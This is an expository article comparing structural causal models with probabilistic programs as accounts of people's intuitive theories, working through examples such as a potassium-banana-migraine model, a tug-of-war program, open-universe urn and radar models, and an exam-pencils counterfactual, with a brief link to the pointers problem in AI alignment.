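# Probabilistic programs and fixed causal graphs as models of what people know about the world

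## What are structural causal models and probabilistic programs?

An intuitive theory is a person's everyday system of concepts and causal laws for some part of the world, such as physical objects or other people's minds. People use these theories to predict what will happen, explain what did happen and imagine what might have happened instead. Since about 2000, cognitive scientists have tried to write such theories down mathematically, and there are now two competing formalisms for doing so. A structural causal model is a fixed list of variables with an equation for each. A probabilistic program is a piece of code that makes random choices, so that every run produces one possible state of the world. The two formalisms overlap a good deal, but their differences matter to anyone who wants to find human concepts inside another system's model of the world, such as an AI's.

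Suppose a six-year-old has a tub of water and two balls of the same size, one heavier than the other. Both sink, and the child predicts that the heavier ball will push the water higher. The prediction is wrong, since only the size of a sunken object matters, but it rests on a small theory. The theory has a concept the child cannot see (weight) and a law connecting it to something the child can see (the water level). Most children between five and seven have some misconception about water displacement, according to *Do it yourself*, an experiment on how children that age revise their causal beliefs. *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children's Reasoning* lists what such theories share with scientific ones: they represent causes, may form hierarchies, explain and predict regularities, and can change when the evidence goes against them. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum,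 in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, add that the theories' central concepts usually stand for things nobody observes directly.

### Structural causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines a structural causal model (SCM) as two sets of variables, V and U, and a set of functions. V contains the variables the model explains. U contains background conditions it leaves unexplained, often called noise. Each variable in V has one function, or equation, that computes its value from its direct causes in V and from the noise. The noise values and the equations together determine the value of every variable in V, so a probability distribution over U yields a distribution over V. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation includes it, and usually has no loops.

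The list of variables is finite, and the modeler has to draw it up beforehand. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that the modeler decides which events to reason about and which to leave in the background, and that one event may therefore count as a cause of another in one model but not in a closely related one. They regard this as a virtue, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model represents the world better.

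A three-variable example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which she never notices. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana on the way to work, and it also makes her likely to get a migraine. Bananas have no effect on migraines. Let K, B and M stand for deficiency, banana and migraine, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The deficiency is present on 20% of days. With it, the banana and the migraine each have probability 0.9; without it, each has probability 0.1. The encyclopedia gives only these probabilities, but the following equations produce them:

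```
K = U_K                               U_K = 1 with probability 0.2
B = K if U_B = 0, otherwise 1 - K     U_B = 1 with probability 0.1
M = K if U_M = 0, otherwise 1 - K     U_M = 1 with probability 0.1
```

The three noise variables are independent. On about nine days in ten, U_M is 0 and the person has a migraine exactly when the deficiency is present. On the remaining days, the person has a migraine exactly when the deficiency is absent, for reasons not included in the model.

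### Conditioning, intervention and counterfactuals

Conditioning means keeping only the possible worlds that agree with an observation. Suppose a colleague sees Cheryl eating a banana. She eats one on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 of all days, and on 0.18 of all days she both eats one and has a deficiency. Seeing the banana therefore raises the probability of a deficiency from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The probability of a migraine also rises, to 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.65. If the colleague had seen no banana, the probability of a migraine would be about 0.12.

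An intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside and lets only its effects change. We calculate the result by replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations unchanged. If somebody hands Cheryl a banana every morning and makes sure she eats it, the equation for B becomes B = 1, and B no longer depends on K. The probability of the deficiency stays at 0.2, so the probability of the migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same as under do(B = 0).

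The gap between 0.65 and 0.26 can change a decision. Suppose eating a banana is worth one unit of pleasure and a migraine is worth minus twenty. If Cheryl calculates expected utility with the conditional probabilities, eating the banana scores about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain. With the interventional probabilities, the scores are −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers think the advice to abstain is bad, because skipping the banana would not improve Cheryl's potassium level.

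Answering a counterfactual question requires both operations, in a fixed order. Suppose Cheryl ate a banana this morning and then had a migraine. Would she have had the migraine if she had not been short of potassium? Pearl answers such questions in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction infers the noise from what happened. Two settings fit this morning. Either Cheryl was deficient and both effects followed, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, or she was not deficient and both went against the odds, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.95 for the ordinary morning and 0.05 for the freak one.
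2. Action replaces the equation for K with K = 0.
3. Prediction solves the new equations with the inferred noise. On the ordinary morning U_M is 0, so the migraine goes away along with the deficiency. On the freak morning U_M is 1 and the migraine stays.

The answer is therefore about 0.05. Without any observations about the day, the probability of a migraine under do(K = 0) is 0.1. The counterfactual probability is lower because this morning's events are good evidence that U_M was 0.

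That number depends on the equations as well as on the probabilities. The migraine equation could instead have two separate noise variables. One would determine whether Cheryl gets a migraine when she is deficient (yes with probability 0.9), and the other whether she gets one when she is not (yes with probability 0.1). All the frequencies and the results of every intervention would stay the same, so no survey or randomized experiment on these three variables could distinguish the two models. But the answer to the same question about this morning would become 0.14, because a migraine on a deficient day gives no information about the value of the other noise variable. In general, someone who knows only the graph and the probabilities can put bounds on a counterfactual probability but cannot calculate its exact value.

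### The same model as a program

Here is Cheryl's model again, written in the programming language Church. Operators come first inside the parentheses, and `(flip 0.2)` returns true with probability 0.2.

```
(define u-k (flip 0.2))
(define u-b (flip 0.1))
(define u-m (flip 0.1))

(define deficiency u-k)
(define banana   (if u-b (not deficiency) deficiency))
(define migraine (if u-m (not deficiency) deficiency))

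(list deficiency banana migraine)
```

One run of the program gives one possible day, and many runs give a distribution over days. Under a sampling semantics, this distribution is what the program means. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) formalize this in *Church*. Each run has an execution trace (they call it an evaluation history), which records every random choice and computed value. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its random choices, and the probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that produce it. The trace in which `u-k` is true and the other two flips are false has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, which is the first number from the abduction step. The probabilities add up to one only if the program halts with probability one, so endless runs can exist in principle, but their total probability must be zero.

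Any finite SCM without loops can be translated into a probabilistic program if a computer can evaluate its equations and sample its noise. Each noise variable becomes a random choice, and each equation becomes a definition, with causes placed before their effects.

Conditioning a program on evidence means running it many times and keeping only the runs that match the evidence. Out of 10,000 runs of Cheryl's program, about 2,600 contain a banana, and about 1,700 of those also contain a migraine, which is the 65% from before. This method, called rejection sampling, is impractical when the evidence is rare, because nearly every run is discarded. Practical systems use more efficient algorithms designed to produce the same distribution. Rejection sampling is still an excellent definition of conditioning, and Goodman and colleagues point out that it doesn't require a new primitive in the language.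 A short recursive function can draw a sample, check it against the evidence, and call itself again if the check fails.

A probabilistic program can contain conditioning steps, which is useful for modeling intuitive psychology. An agent in the program chooses an action by conditioning on having reached its goal. An observer in the same program then infers the goal by conditioning on the agent having chosen that action.

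Intervening on a program means editing it so that an expression has a particular value regardless of its former causes, as described in *Patterns of inference*, a chapter of the Church-based online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*. If the banana line becomes `(define banana true)`, about 2,600 of 10,000 runs (26%) contain a migraine. A counterfactual requires two copies of the definitions that share one set of random choices. *Typed abstractions for causal probabilistic programming* uses this method for a car that fails to start. The observation goes in the copy that represents the actual world, and the edit goes in the other copy, which produces the answer.

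The order of the lines carries causal information that the distribution lacks. A programmer could reproduce all of Cheryl's frequencies by drawing the banana first, with probability 0.26, then the deficiency, with a probability that depends on the banana, and then the migraine. In that version, forcing the banana to be true would raise the probability of a migraine to 65%. Basis' *Tutorial I*, a guide to causal modeling in the language Pyro, notes that programmers routinely put causal knowledge into their code beyond the joint distribution it defines.

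### Functions, recursion and memory

So far the program is only an SCM in different notation. It covers one person on one day. To cover more, turn the variables into functions:

```
(define deficiency
  (mem (lambda (person day)
    (if (flip 0.3)
        (flip 0.2)
        (deficiency person (- day 1))))))

(define migraine
  (mem (lambda (person day)
    (if (flip 0.1)
        (not (deficiency person day))
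        (deficiency person day)))))
```

The word `lambda` introduces a function and lists its inputs, here a person and a day. A call such as `(migraine 'cheryl 5)` runs the function's code for Cheryl on day 5, and that code calls `deficiency` for the same person and day. The programmer doesn't have to list the people in the model in advance, because a call can use any new name.

The definition of `deficiency` is recursive, meaning that it calls itself. On 30% of days, a person's potassium status is drawn again, with the same 0.2 probability of deficiency as before. On other days it carries over from the previous day, when it may also have been carried over. The number of days a run goes back is random and has no upper limit. The program still halts with probability one, because the chance of going back at least n days is 0.7 to the power n. Fewer than one run in a thousand goes back twenty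 days.

The operator `mem` memoizes a function, so that the function makes its random choices once for each distinct set of inputs and afterwards returns the stored value for the rest of the run. Without it, each call to `deficiency` would flip new coins, and Cheryl could be short of potassium in one line of the program and fine in the next. Memoization only saves time in ordinary programming, but it changes the meaning of a probabilistic program. Two separate fair flips agree half the time, while two calls to one memoized flip always agree. Goodman and colleagues introduce `mem` with the example of eye color, which differs at random from person to person but should stay the same each time the program looks up Bob's.

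Because the program stores values, evidence about one day can also change its predictions for the next. If Cheryl has a migraine on Monday, the probability that she was deficient that day is 0.69. The deficiency carries over to Tuesday with probability 0.7, so her chance of a migraine on Tuesday rises from 0.26 to about 0.54. The three-variable SCM has no variables for Tuesday. Somebody could write a larger SCM with separate variables for each person and each day up to some limit, but would have to write another if the limit proved too low. The program's distribution covers an infinite set of possible people, but the computer constructs only the parts needed to answer a question, as Probabilistic Models of Cognition's *Generative models* explains for the eye-color case.

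Functions like these still use names that are fixed in advance. Models that do not fix how many objects exist, or which observations come from the same object, are called open-universe models.

### From causal networks to a language of thought

Psychologists came to these models through causal Bayes nets. A causal Bayes net has the graph of an SCM, but instead of equations and noise it has, for each variable, the probability of each value given its direct causes. That is enough for conditioning and intervention, but not in general for counterfactuals. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2002), in *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, asked how people draw causal conclusions from one or a few observations. They proposed that people do Bayesian inference over possible causal graphs, and that intuitive theories supply strong expectations about which graphs are plausible. In 2004, Alison Gopnik and colleagues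 proposed Bayes nets as an account of how children learn about causes. According to *Causal beliefs about depression in different cultural groups*, experiments mostly confirmed the approach's predictions, but they had tested Western students on artificial scenarios.

In the 2002 proposal, people already use a theory to generate a causal graph for the situation at hand. Goodman and colleagues' main objection to Bayes nets is that they cannot represent such a theory. An intuitive theory of physics has to cover endlessly many arrangements of objects, but a Bayes net has a fixed, finite set of variables, so each new arrangement needs a new net. After the 2002 proposal, researchers tried hierarchical models that use logical templates to generate graphs. These helped with some kinds of causal learning, but Goodman and colleagues considered them too coarse for everyday physics and psychology.

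Church, a probabilistic programming language from 2008, offered a way to write down knowledge of how things are generated. In 2014 Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg applied this idea to the mind and proposed the probabilistic language of thought hypothesis. Informally, it holds that concepts encode probabilistic knowledge of how things and events come about, and that people combine concepts much as a language combines words. Formally, it holds that concepts are stochastic functions (functions that make random choices) in a universal probabilistic programming language, which is one that can express any probability distribution a computer can compute.

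The standard example of a probabilistic program models a game of tug-of-war. Each player has a strength that stays the same across matches, drawn from a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. In each match, a player has a 10% chance of being lazy and pulling at half strength, and the team with the greater total pull wins. Four short functions define all of this, and they work for teams of any size with any members. If Bob and one teammate beat two opponents, the estimate of Bob's strength rises from 10 to about 11. If Bob's team of three beats a team of six, it rises to about 13.

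Gerstenberg and Goodman tested the model in 2012 with ping-pong tournaments. Participants saw the results of a few matches and judged how strong one player was. Across twenty tournaments, their average judgments correlated with the program's estimates at 0.98. In a second experiment, a commentator revealed that a player had been lazy in a particular match. Participants revised their judgments, and the correlation was 0.97. The program's estimates also correlated with individuals' judgments, with medians of 0.92 and 0.86.

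These very good fits are evidence that people reason with something like strength and laziness, and combine evidence in a roughly Bayesian way. They don't favor a program over a graph, because every tournament in the study was small and finite, and a Bayes net built for that one tournament would have made exactly the same predictions. The case for a program is that one short set of definitions covered all twenty tournaments and would cover the next one too, whereas something else would have to construct a net for each tournament. But a language that can express every computable distribution rules out almost nothing by itself, so the hypothesis becomes testable only when someone specifies particular programs, as in the ping-pong study. Goodman and colleagues intend their programs to describe what people know and which inferences that knowledge supports, and they leave open what algorithm the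 brain runs.

Pearl had settled how to perform an intervention, written do(), on equations, but the move to programs reopened the question. In the slides for *Understanding "why"*, Gerstenberg contrasts a three-node causal network with programs that contain objects, forces, mechanisms, space and time, and asks how to perform do() in a program. This was easy in Cheryl's nine-line program, but it is harder when an edit changes which random choices the program makes afterward.

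### Why an AI's model needs a target to translate into

The choice between these formalisms matters for AI because people's values refer to things in their own models of the world. Someone who wants a diamond to stay in its vault, or a friend to be happy, cares about the diamond and the friend, not just a camera image of them. *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 piece by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes the difficulty this creates. It models a human as an agent whose utility depends on latent variables, the unobserved quantities that a world model infers from the senses. An AI that plans with the human's model will inherit its mistakes, while an AI that plans with its own, better model may find that the quantities the human cares about are not defined there. For example, a person might value the happiness of ghosts, which probably correspond to nothing in the world. Trees are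 more promising, since even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the human's latent variables, and to say what "correspond" means. A solution would be a translation between models, which researchers formalize as an abstraction map, and it would require an explicit form of the human's model to translate into. Wentworth's own setup combines the two formalisms, since the human's model is a causal graph so large that the human never writes it out in full and only expands pieces of it as needed, the way a program does.

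## How can a model cover objects nobody has counted?

Someone who understands tug-of-war can follow a match between complete strangers. The tug-of-war program can handle strangers too, because its definitions never mention a particular player. Here it is in full, lightly adapted from the version that Goodman and colleagues give:

```
(define strength
  (mem (lambda (player) (gaussian 10 3))))

(define lazy
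  (mem (lambda (player match) (flip 0.1))))

(define (team-strength team match)
  (sum (map (lambda (player)
              (* (strength player)
                 (if (lazy player match) 0.5 1)))
            team)))

(define (winner team1 team2 match)
  (if (> (team-strength team1 match)
         (team-strength team2 match))
      'team1
      'team2))
```

The first two functions, `strength` and `lazy`, both use `mem`. `strength` takes only a player, so Bob is as strong in his fifth match as in his first, but `lazy` also takes a match, so the program flips a new coin each time Bob plays. This difference in inputs lets the program distinguish a lasting trait from a passing state. `team-strength` adds up how hard the players on a list pull, and the list can have any length. `winner` then compares the two teams' totals.

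A win with one teammate against two opponents raises the estimate of Bob's strength only from 10 to about 11, because the teammate may deserve the credit or an opponent may have been lazy. If Bob had beaten a single opponent on his own, the estimate would be about 11.5. The win by Bob's team of three against six brings the estimate to about 13, one standard deviation above the mean. A typical team of six pulls twice as hard as a typical team of three, so the winners must be unusually strong, or the losers weak or lazy, or both.

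A Bayes net for the match between pairs needs eleven variables: four strengths, four laziness variables, two team totals and a winner. The match of three against six needs twenty-one. The same program covers both. A user can also condition on evidence that nobody planned for when writing the program, without adding a definition. For example, the evidence could be that Bob and Mary beat Jane and Jim, and that Jane is more than twice as strong as Mary.

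### Ping-pong tournaments

In *Ping Pong in Church*, Gerstenberg and Goodman (2012) tested these four definitions on 30 participants. The experiment used twenty ping-pong tournaments of three matches each, eight between single players and twelve between pairs. Every tournament had new players, identified by their initials and jersey colors. For each tournament, participants rated the strength of one player, A, on a slider from "very weak" to "very strong".

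The tournaments gave different amounts of evidence about A's strength. In some, A beat the same opponent, B, three times. In others, A beat B once, and B then either beat two other players or lost to both. In others still, A beat three different opponents. The remaining single-player tournaments reversed all the results. Participants rated A strongest after three wins against different people, and weakest (among the tournaments A won) when B then lost to both other players.

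The program's estimates had an overall correlation of 0.98 with participants' average ratings, but one prediction failed. The program predicted that beating B once, when B then beats two others, should count for slightly more than beating B three times. Participants rated the two cases nearly the same (26.2 and 27.8 on a scale ending at 50), and only 16 of the 30 leaned in the predicted direction. Gerstenberg and Goodman point out that the program would match these averages if players were lazy more often. But they had told participants that the chance of laziness was 10%, so this explanation works only if people disregarded that number. They had also told participants that each player's strength was fixed. The close overall fit is therefore better evidence of how people combine strength and laziness than of whether they would have thought of those concepts unaided.

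In the follow-up experiment, 20 participants rated A both before and after the commentator reported that a player had been lazy. If B had been lazy in the only match against A, B's later victories no longer reflected well on A, and the ratings dropped considerably. If A had beaten B three times, one lazy match had little effect. If the lazy player had no connection to A, the ratings did not fall, so participants weren't just drifting toward the middle of the scale. Gerstenberg and Goodman reached the correlation of 0.97 with this new kind of evidence without changing the program, because it already included `lazy` and they could condition on it.

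People could still have built a small graph for each tournament from more general knowledge. Later experiments with sports vignettes examined this possibility.

### Objects without names

The experimenters decided how many ping-pong players there were, and every player had initials. Outside the laboratory, objects seldom come labeled. In 2002 the citation index CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by Russell and Norvig, because its software treated differently worded references to the same textbook as different books.

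In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes closed-universe models from open-universe models. A closed-universe model assumes that different names refer to different objects and that every object has a name. An open-universe model makes neither assumption. Suppose a database records that Bill is the father of William and of Junior. Under the closed-universe assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, he has at least one, since William and Junior may be the same person, and there is no upper limit.

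Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *BLOG*, introduced a language for writing probability models of this kind. Its main novelty is the number statement, a line that adds a random number of objects to the possible world. Ordinary equations only set the properties of objects that are already there. One of the examples in Milch (2007), in *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, is an urn with an unknown number of balls. Somebody draws a ball, looks at its color in poor light, puts it back and draws again. In simplified notation:

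```
#Ball         ~ Poisson(6)
TrueColor(b)  ~ blue or green, 0.5 each
BallDrawn(d)  ~ Uniform(all balls)
ObsColor(d)   ~ TrueColor(BallDrawn(d)) with probability 0.8,
                otherwise the other color
```

The top line is the number statement. It uses a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6, which gives a probability to every whole number from zero up. The remaining lines give each ball a color, pick a ball for each draw and produce the color the observer reports.

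This model can calculate the probability that the first two draws produced the same ball, whereas a list of named balls would require assuming the answer. With n balls in the urn the chance is 1/n, and averaging over the possible values of n gives about 0.21. A single ball drawn twice looks blue both times with probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34, while two different balls both look blue with probability 0.25. Two blue reports therefore raise the chance of a single ball to about 0.26. One blue and one green report lower it to about 0.14, but not to zero, because the observer makes mistakes.

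### How people judge number and identity

In *Object discovery and identification*, the psychologists Kemp, Jern and Xu tested whether people reason like this. They wrote a BLOG-style model and showed 12 adults a computer display of an urn. A robotic arm drew balls from the urn and returned them. Each ball had a serial number visible only under ultraviolet light, so the experimenters could choose which draws to identify.

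In one condition, the first four draws were all the same ball. The chance of this would be 1 in 27 with three balls in the urn and 1 in 1,000 with ten, so an ideal reasoner concludes that the urn holds very few balls. In another condition, the four draws were all different balls, which suggests that the urn holds many. Participants agreed with the model in both conditions. Those who kept seeing the same ball grew more confident that the next one would be the same. Those who saw a different ball each time grew more confident that the next would be new, and they inferred that the urn held balls they had never seen.

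A well-known model of categorization, the Dirichlet process mixture, gets this wrong even though it always allows for new objects. The probability it gives to the next object being new depends only on the number of draws, so it is the same after four repeats as after four different balls. A more flexible related model also failed to reproduce people's growing confidence that the next ball would be new. Both models assume an infinite population, which isn't enough to explain what people do. The participants seem to have treated the number of balls as finite but unknown, and to have estimated it.

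People also learned from draws they could not identify. Kemp and colleagues showed participants four draws of the same white ball, mixed with gray draws whose serial numbers were hidden. When gray draws were as common as white ones, the natural conclusion was that there was one white ball and one gray. When gray draws were three times as common, participants' estimates of the total rose, as the model predicted, but the model was wrong about which total they would find most likely.

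In a third experiment, 40 participants judged how much the eggs of an imaginary species vary in size. They all saw eight draws of an egg, every one the same size. Other objects in the urn suggested to half of the participants that it contained about four eggs, and to the other half that it contained only one, drawn eight times. Seeing one egg eight times gives little evidence about how much a species varies, so the second group should have expected more variation. It did, but the difference was small and only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

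The model matched people's answers poorly when evidence was scarce. After only one or two informative draws, most participants gave the same rating to all thirteen possible answers, from exactly one ball to more than twelve, while the model's probabilities fell as the number rose. The samples were also small. The experiments support the claim that people can draw sensible conclusions about how many objects there are and which sightings are of the same object, even when they are unsure of both, but they don't show that people's models have no upper limit on the number of objects.

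### Four blips on a radar screen

Milch and colleagues' best-known example is a radar screen. An unknown number of aircraft are in the area, and each may or may not produce a blip. In the full model aircraft move, some blips are false alarms, and each blip has a source, which is either an aircraft or nothing. A simplified version has a single scan and no false alarms:

```
#Aircraft           ~ Poisson(5)
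#Blip(Source = a)   ~ 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0
```

The lower line is also a number statement, but the objects it adds come from other objects. Each aircraft a produces one blip or none. If four blips appear, how likely is it that the radar missed at least one aircraft?

For four blips and m missed aircraft, there must be 4 + m aircraft, of which the radar detects exactly four. The probability of that is

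```
P(4 blips, m missed)
  = [e^-5 × 5^(4+m) / (4+m)!] × [(4+m)! / (4! × m!)] × 0.8^4 × 0.2^m
  = [e^-4 × 4^4 / 4!] × [e^-1 × 1^m / m!]
```

The last line is a product of two Poisson probabilities, one with mean 4 for the blips and one with mean 1 for the missed aircraft. Since the blips appear only in the left-hand factor, seeing them doesn't change the probabilities for how many aircraft were missed. The chance that none were missed is e^-1, or 0.37, so the chance that at least one was missed is 0.63, whether the screen shows no blips or forty. This independence is a peculiarity of the Poisson distribution, and other priors would make the number of blips informative.

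The answer concerns aircraft that left no trace. In Russell's version of the model, aircraft move independently of each other. If a modeler let them affect each other's movements, a missed aircraft could be inferred from its effect on one that the radar did detect. Russell compares this to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from observations of Uranus.

### Listing slots in advance

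A defender of fixed graphs can reply that this calculation doesn't need to allow for an unlimited number of aircraft. The graph could have six slots, each with one variable for whether it contains an aircraft and another for whether the radar detects it. A finite list of variables could then describe every world with up to six aircraft.

To stay close to the original model, the modeler has to make each slot's existence variable depend on the others, so that the total number of aircraft follows a Poisson distribution cut off at six. After four blips, the number missed can then be 0, 1 or 2, with relative weights 1, 1 and 1/2. The chance that at least one was missed is 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. This is surprisingly close to the original model's 0.63, given that the six-slot graph leaves out totals above six, which have a prior probability of 24%. If each slot were instead filled independently with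 probability 5/6, the average number of aircraft would still be 5, but the chance of a missed aircraft after four blips would be 0.75.

It does less well on other days:

| Slots | Chance of a missed aircraft after 4 blips | Chance of a missed aircraft after 6 blips | Scans with more blips than slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 0 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.3% |
| No limit | 0.63 | 0.63 | None |

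After six blips, the six-slot graph rules out a seventh aircraft. After seven, the evidence has probability zero, so the graph has no worlds left on which to base an answer. Ten slots are enough for nearly every scan, and twenty would make the error negligible.

The bound is a bigger problem for counterfactuals. Suppose four blips appeared, and we ask whether the radar would have missed any aircraft if there had been five more. The open-universe program keeps what it has inferred about the actual aircraft, adds five, and randomly draws whether the radar detects each new one. The radar detects every aircraft only if it detected all the original ones (probability 0.37) and also detects the five extra ones (0.8^5, or 0.33), so the probability that it misses at least one is about 0.88. The six-slot graph has no way to represent this case, because four aircraft certainly exist, five more would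 make at least nine, and it has no variables for any beyond the sixth.

Twenty slots would answer that question too. But Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, also want a model to evaluate the claim that with more than 100 aircraft the radar would miss at least one, which twenty slots cannot do. The two-line program can answer every question of this kind. A large enough finite graph can answer any one of them, but no finite graph can answer them all. Ibeling and Icard therefore allow infinitely many slots, including one for the position of the 77th aircraft, which takes the value "undefined" if there is no such aircraft. Under certain restrictions, equations with infinitely many variables can make exactly the same causal claims as programs, so the limitation comes from the finite list and not from the use of equations.

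Even research on open worlds often sets an upper bound on the number of objects. Braun and Möller (2020), in *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models*, mention a semantics for "open-world" probabilistic databases that keeps a fixed upper bound on its domains. Kemp and colleagues limited their urn to 1,000 balls for convenience and because their prior, which makes n balls 1/n as likely as one ball, has an infinite sum without a limit. No participant's answer could have depended on the 1,001st ball. One of Russell's examples of an open-universe model, about burglar alarms and earthquakes, has at most three regions with at most four houses each. It allows 317,680,374 possible worlds, but a graph with 31 variables would cover them all.

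A generous upper bound on the number of objects is good enough when larger numbers are very improbable given the evidence and no question or intervention will raise the count above the bound. The second condition is easy to overlook. A bound based on past numbers of aircraft is no longer safe once somebody can build more, and an AI system that can build or copy things may do so.

Giving a graph more slots for possible objects also makes it harder to use. Suppose an air traffic controller wants no two aircraft to come too close together. A program can state this as one condition on all pairs, but a graph needs a separate variable for each pair of slots, which means 15 variables for six slots, 190 for twenty and 499,500 for a thousand. The number of ways to match observations to slots grows even faster. Four blips can come from six slots in 360 different ways and from twenty slots in 116,280,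 and most of these differ only in how the slots are numbered. Poole (2007) calls the matching of described objects with things in the world the correspondence problem, and proposes a semantics that avoids searching through every possible match.

A plain graph also needs a separate equation for each slot, whereas the program has one detection probability for all aircraft. Nothing in the graph requires the equations to agree, so if the radar turns out to be worse than expected at detecting the aircraft in slot 1, a modeler who wants that to affect slot 14 has to connect the two by hand. Russell recounts that researchers who first met this problem wrote ordinary loops to generate their graphs. That works, but it puts the general knowledge about aircraft in the loop, which is itself a program.

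Russell concedes that general-purpose inference for open-universe models "remains too slow" and that most real applications need specially designed algorithms. NET-VISA, a system for detecting nuclear tests from seismic signals, is one such application. Of 27,294 seismic events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, it missed 11.1%, while the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4%. This is good evidence that open-universe models can work on a global scale, but weaker evidence that openness is why NET-VISA missed fewer events, because it also contains a detailed model of how seismic waves travel and how stations detect them.

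BLOG's inference algorithm constructs only the variables that bear on the evidence and the question, so the computer never handles infinitely many aircraft. Each step of the calculation uses a finite graph, but the graph isn't fixed, because the algorithm can add and remove objects as it goes. The same model also produces a different set of variables for a different question.

### Five more students

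So far the extra objects have been independent of everything else, so five more aircraft just meant five more chances to miss one. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Icard, adding objects may change the rest of the situation. Some students have come to take an exam. Students usually forget their pencils, and there may be spares. To be fair, the spares are handed out only if there are enough for everyone who needs one. All the students are in fact prepared. If there had been another five students, would they all have been prepared?

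That depends on why there were enough pencils. The program that Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, gives for this case looks roughly like this:

```
M := is there a mechanism that matches pencils to students?
N := number of students
C := N if M is true, otherwise a random number of spare pencils
for i from 1 to N:  S_i := did student i bring a pencil?
E := is C at least the number of students without a pencil?
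for i from 1 to N:  A_i := S_i or E      (student i is prepared)
```

If there is a mechanism, such as an organizer who counts heads and fetches that many pencils, changing N to N + 5 also changes C, and the additional students are certain to be prepared. If there is no mechanism and there just happened to be enough spares, the intervention leaves C unchanged. The five newcomers may then use up the surplus, leaving none for anyone still without a pencil.

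If nobody knows whether there is a mechanism, the program has to infer this from the fact that everyone was prepared. Icard leaves the probabilities open, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose ten students came, students never bring their own pencils, and a mechanism is as likely as not. Without a mechanism, there is a 10% chance of at least ten spare pencils and a 2% chance of at least fifteen. The chance that all ten students are prepared is therefore 100% with a mechanism and 10% without one, so learning that they were all prepared raises the probability of a mechanism from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If there was no mechanism, there were at least ten spares, and the chance that there were at least fifteen is 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The probability that everyone would have been prepared if fifteen students had come is therefore 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.2, or about 0.93.

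Here too, a graph with thirty slots for students would produce the same number, and Icard doesn't claim that other frameworks are incapable of such reasoning, only that it comes very naturally in programs. The loop runs up to whatever N is, so raising N creates variables for the new students along with the rules that govern them. Icard notes that this dependence is odd, because the number of students determines whether there is an eleventh student at all, while forgetfulness causes a student to arrive without a pencil. The program's causal graph has the same kind of arrow for both, which Icard finds convenient because a question about five more students involves both kinds of dependence at once.

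## When does a program make the same causal claims as a causal graph?

Cheryl's program and Cheryl's equations agree on every question about bananas and migraines, whether it concerns an observation, an intervention or a counterfactual. But some programs give combinations of answers that no SCM with the same variables can give. A theorem from 2019 helps to explain why most of these conflicts go away when the modeler adds a few variables, but one difference remains however many the modeler adds.

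### Holding a variable fixed during a run

The equations of an SCM have no order in time. After an intervention replaces one of them, we look for values that satisfy all the equations at once. A program runs one step at a time, so Icard defines an intervention on a program as holding a variable fixed for the whole run. The modified program runs the same code, except that it sets the variable at the start and skips every later instruction to change it, so any line that reads the variable gets the new value.

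Icard illustrates this with a race between a tortoise and a hare:

```
T[0] := 1;  H[0] := 0;  t := 0
while H[t] < T[t]:
    T[t+1] := T[t] + 1
    H[t+1] := H[t]
    if flip(1/4) then H[t+1] := H[t] + uniform(1, 7)
    t := t + 1
```

The tortoise starts one unit ahead and moves one unit per step. The hare usually sleeps, but with probability 1/4 it jumps forward by one to seven units. The race ends when the hare catches or passes the tortoise.

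Without intervention, the hare catches up by time 2 with probability 0.36. If we hold H[1] at 1, the tortoise will be at 3 by time 2, so the hare needs a jump of at least two units. The chance of that is 1/4 × 6/7, or 0.21, which is lower because the intervention excludes the runs in which the hare wins on its first jump.

Suppose the hare jumped one unit at the first step, slept through the second and jumped three units at the third, which brought it level with the tortoise at 4. A counterfactual question is whether it would still have caught up by time 3 if it had not moved at the first step. Abduction recovers the random choices, which were no jump at the second step and a jump of three at the third. Action holds H[1] at 0. Prediction reruns the program with the same choices, which puts the hare at 3 and the tortoise at 4, so the hare would not have caught up.

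To work out whether the hare would have caught up by time 4, the program has to make new random choices for the fourth step, because the actual race was over by then. The tortoise moves to 5, and the hare again needs a jump of at least two, so its probability of catching up is 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14, or about 0.21. If we knew nothing about the actual race, the same intervention would give the hare a 0.38 chance of catching up by time 4, because it might have made a long jump at the second or third step.

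The modified program still flips the coin for the first step and ignores the result, because Icard's programs read their random bits from a tape in order. If it skipped that flip, every later step would use a bit meant for an earlier one, and the hare's actual jumps would happen at the wrong times. An intervention that changes how many flips a program makes can still cause this problem. A programmer can avoid it by memoizing the flips by time step, as the tug-of-war program memoizes laziness by match.

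### Bea, Cam and the composition axiom

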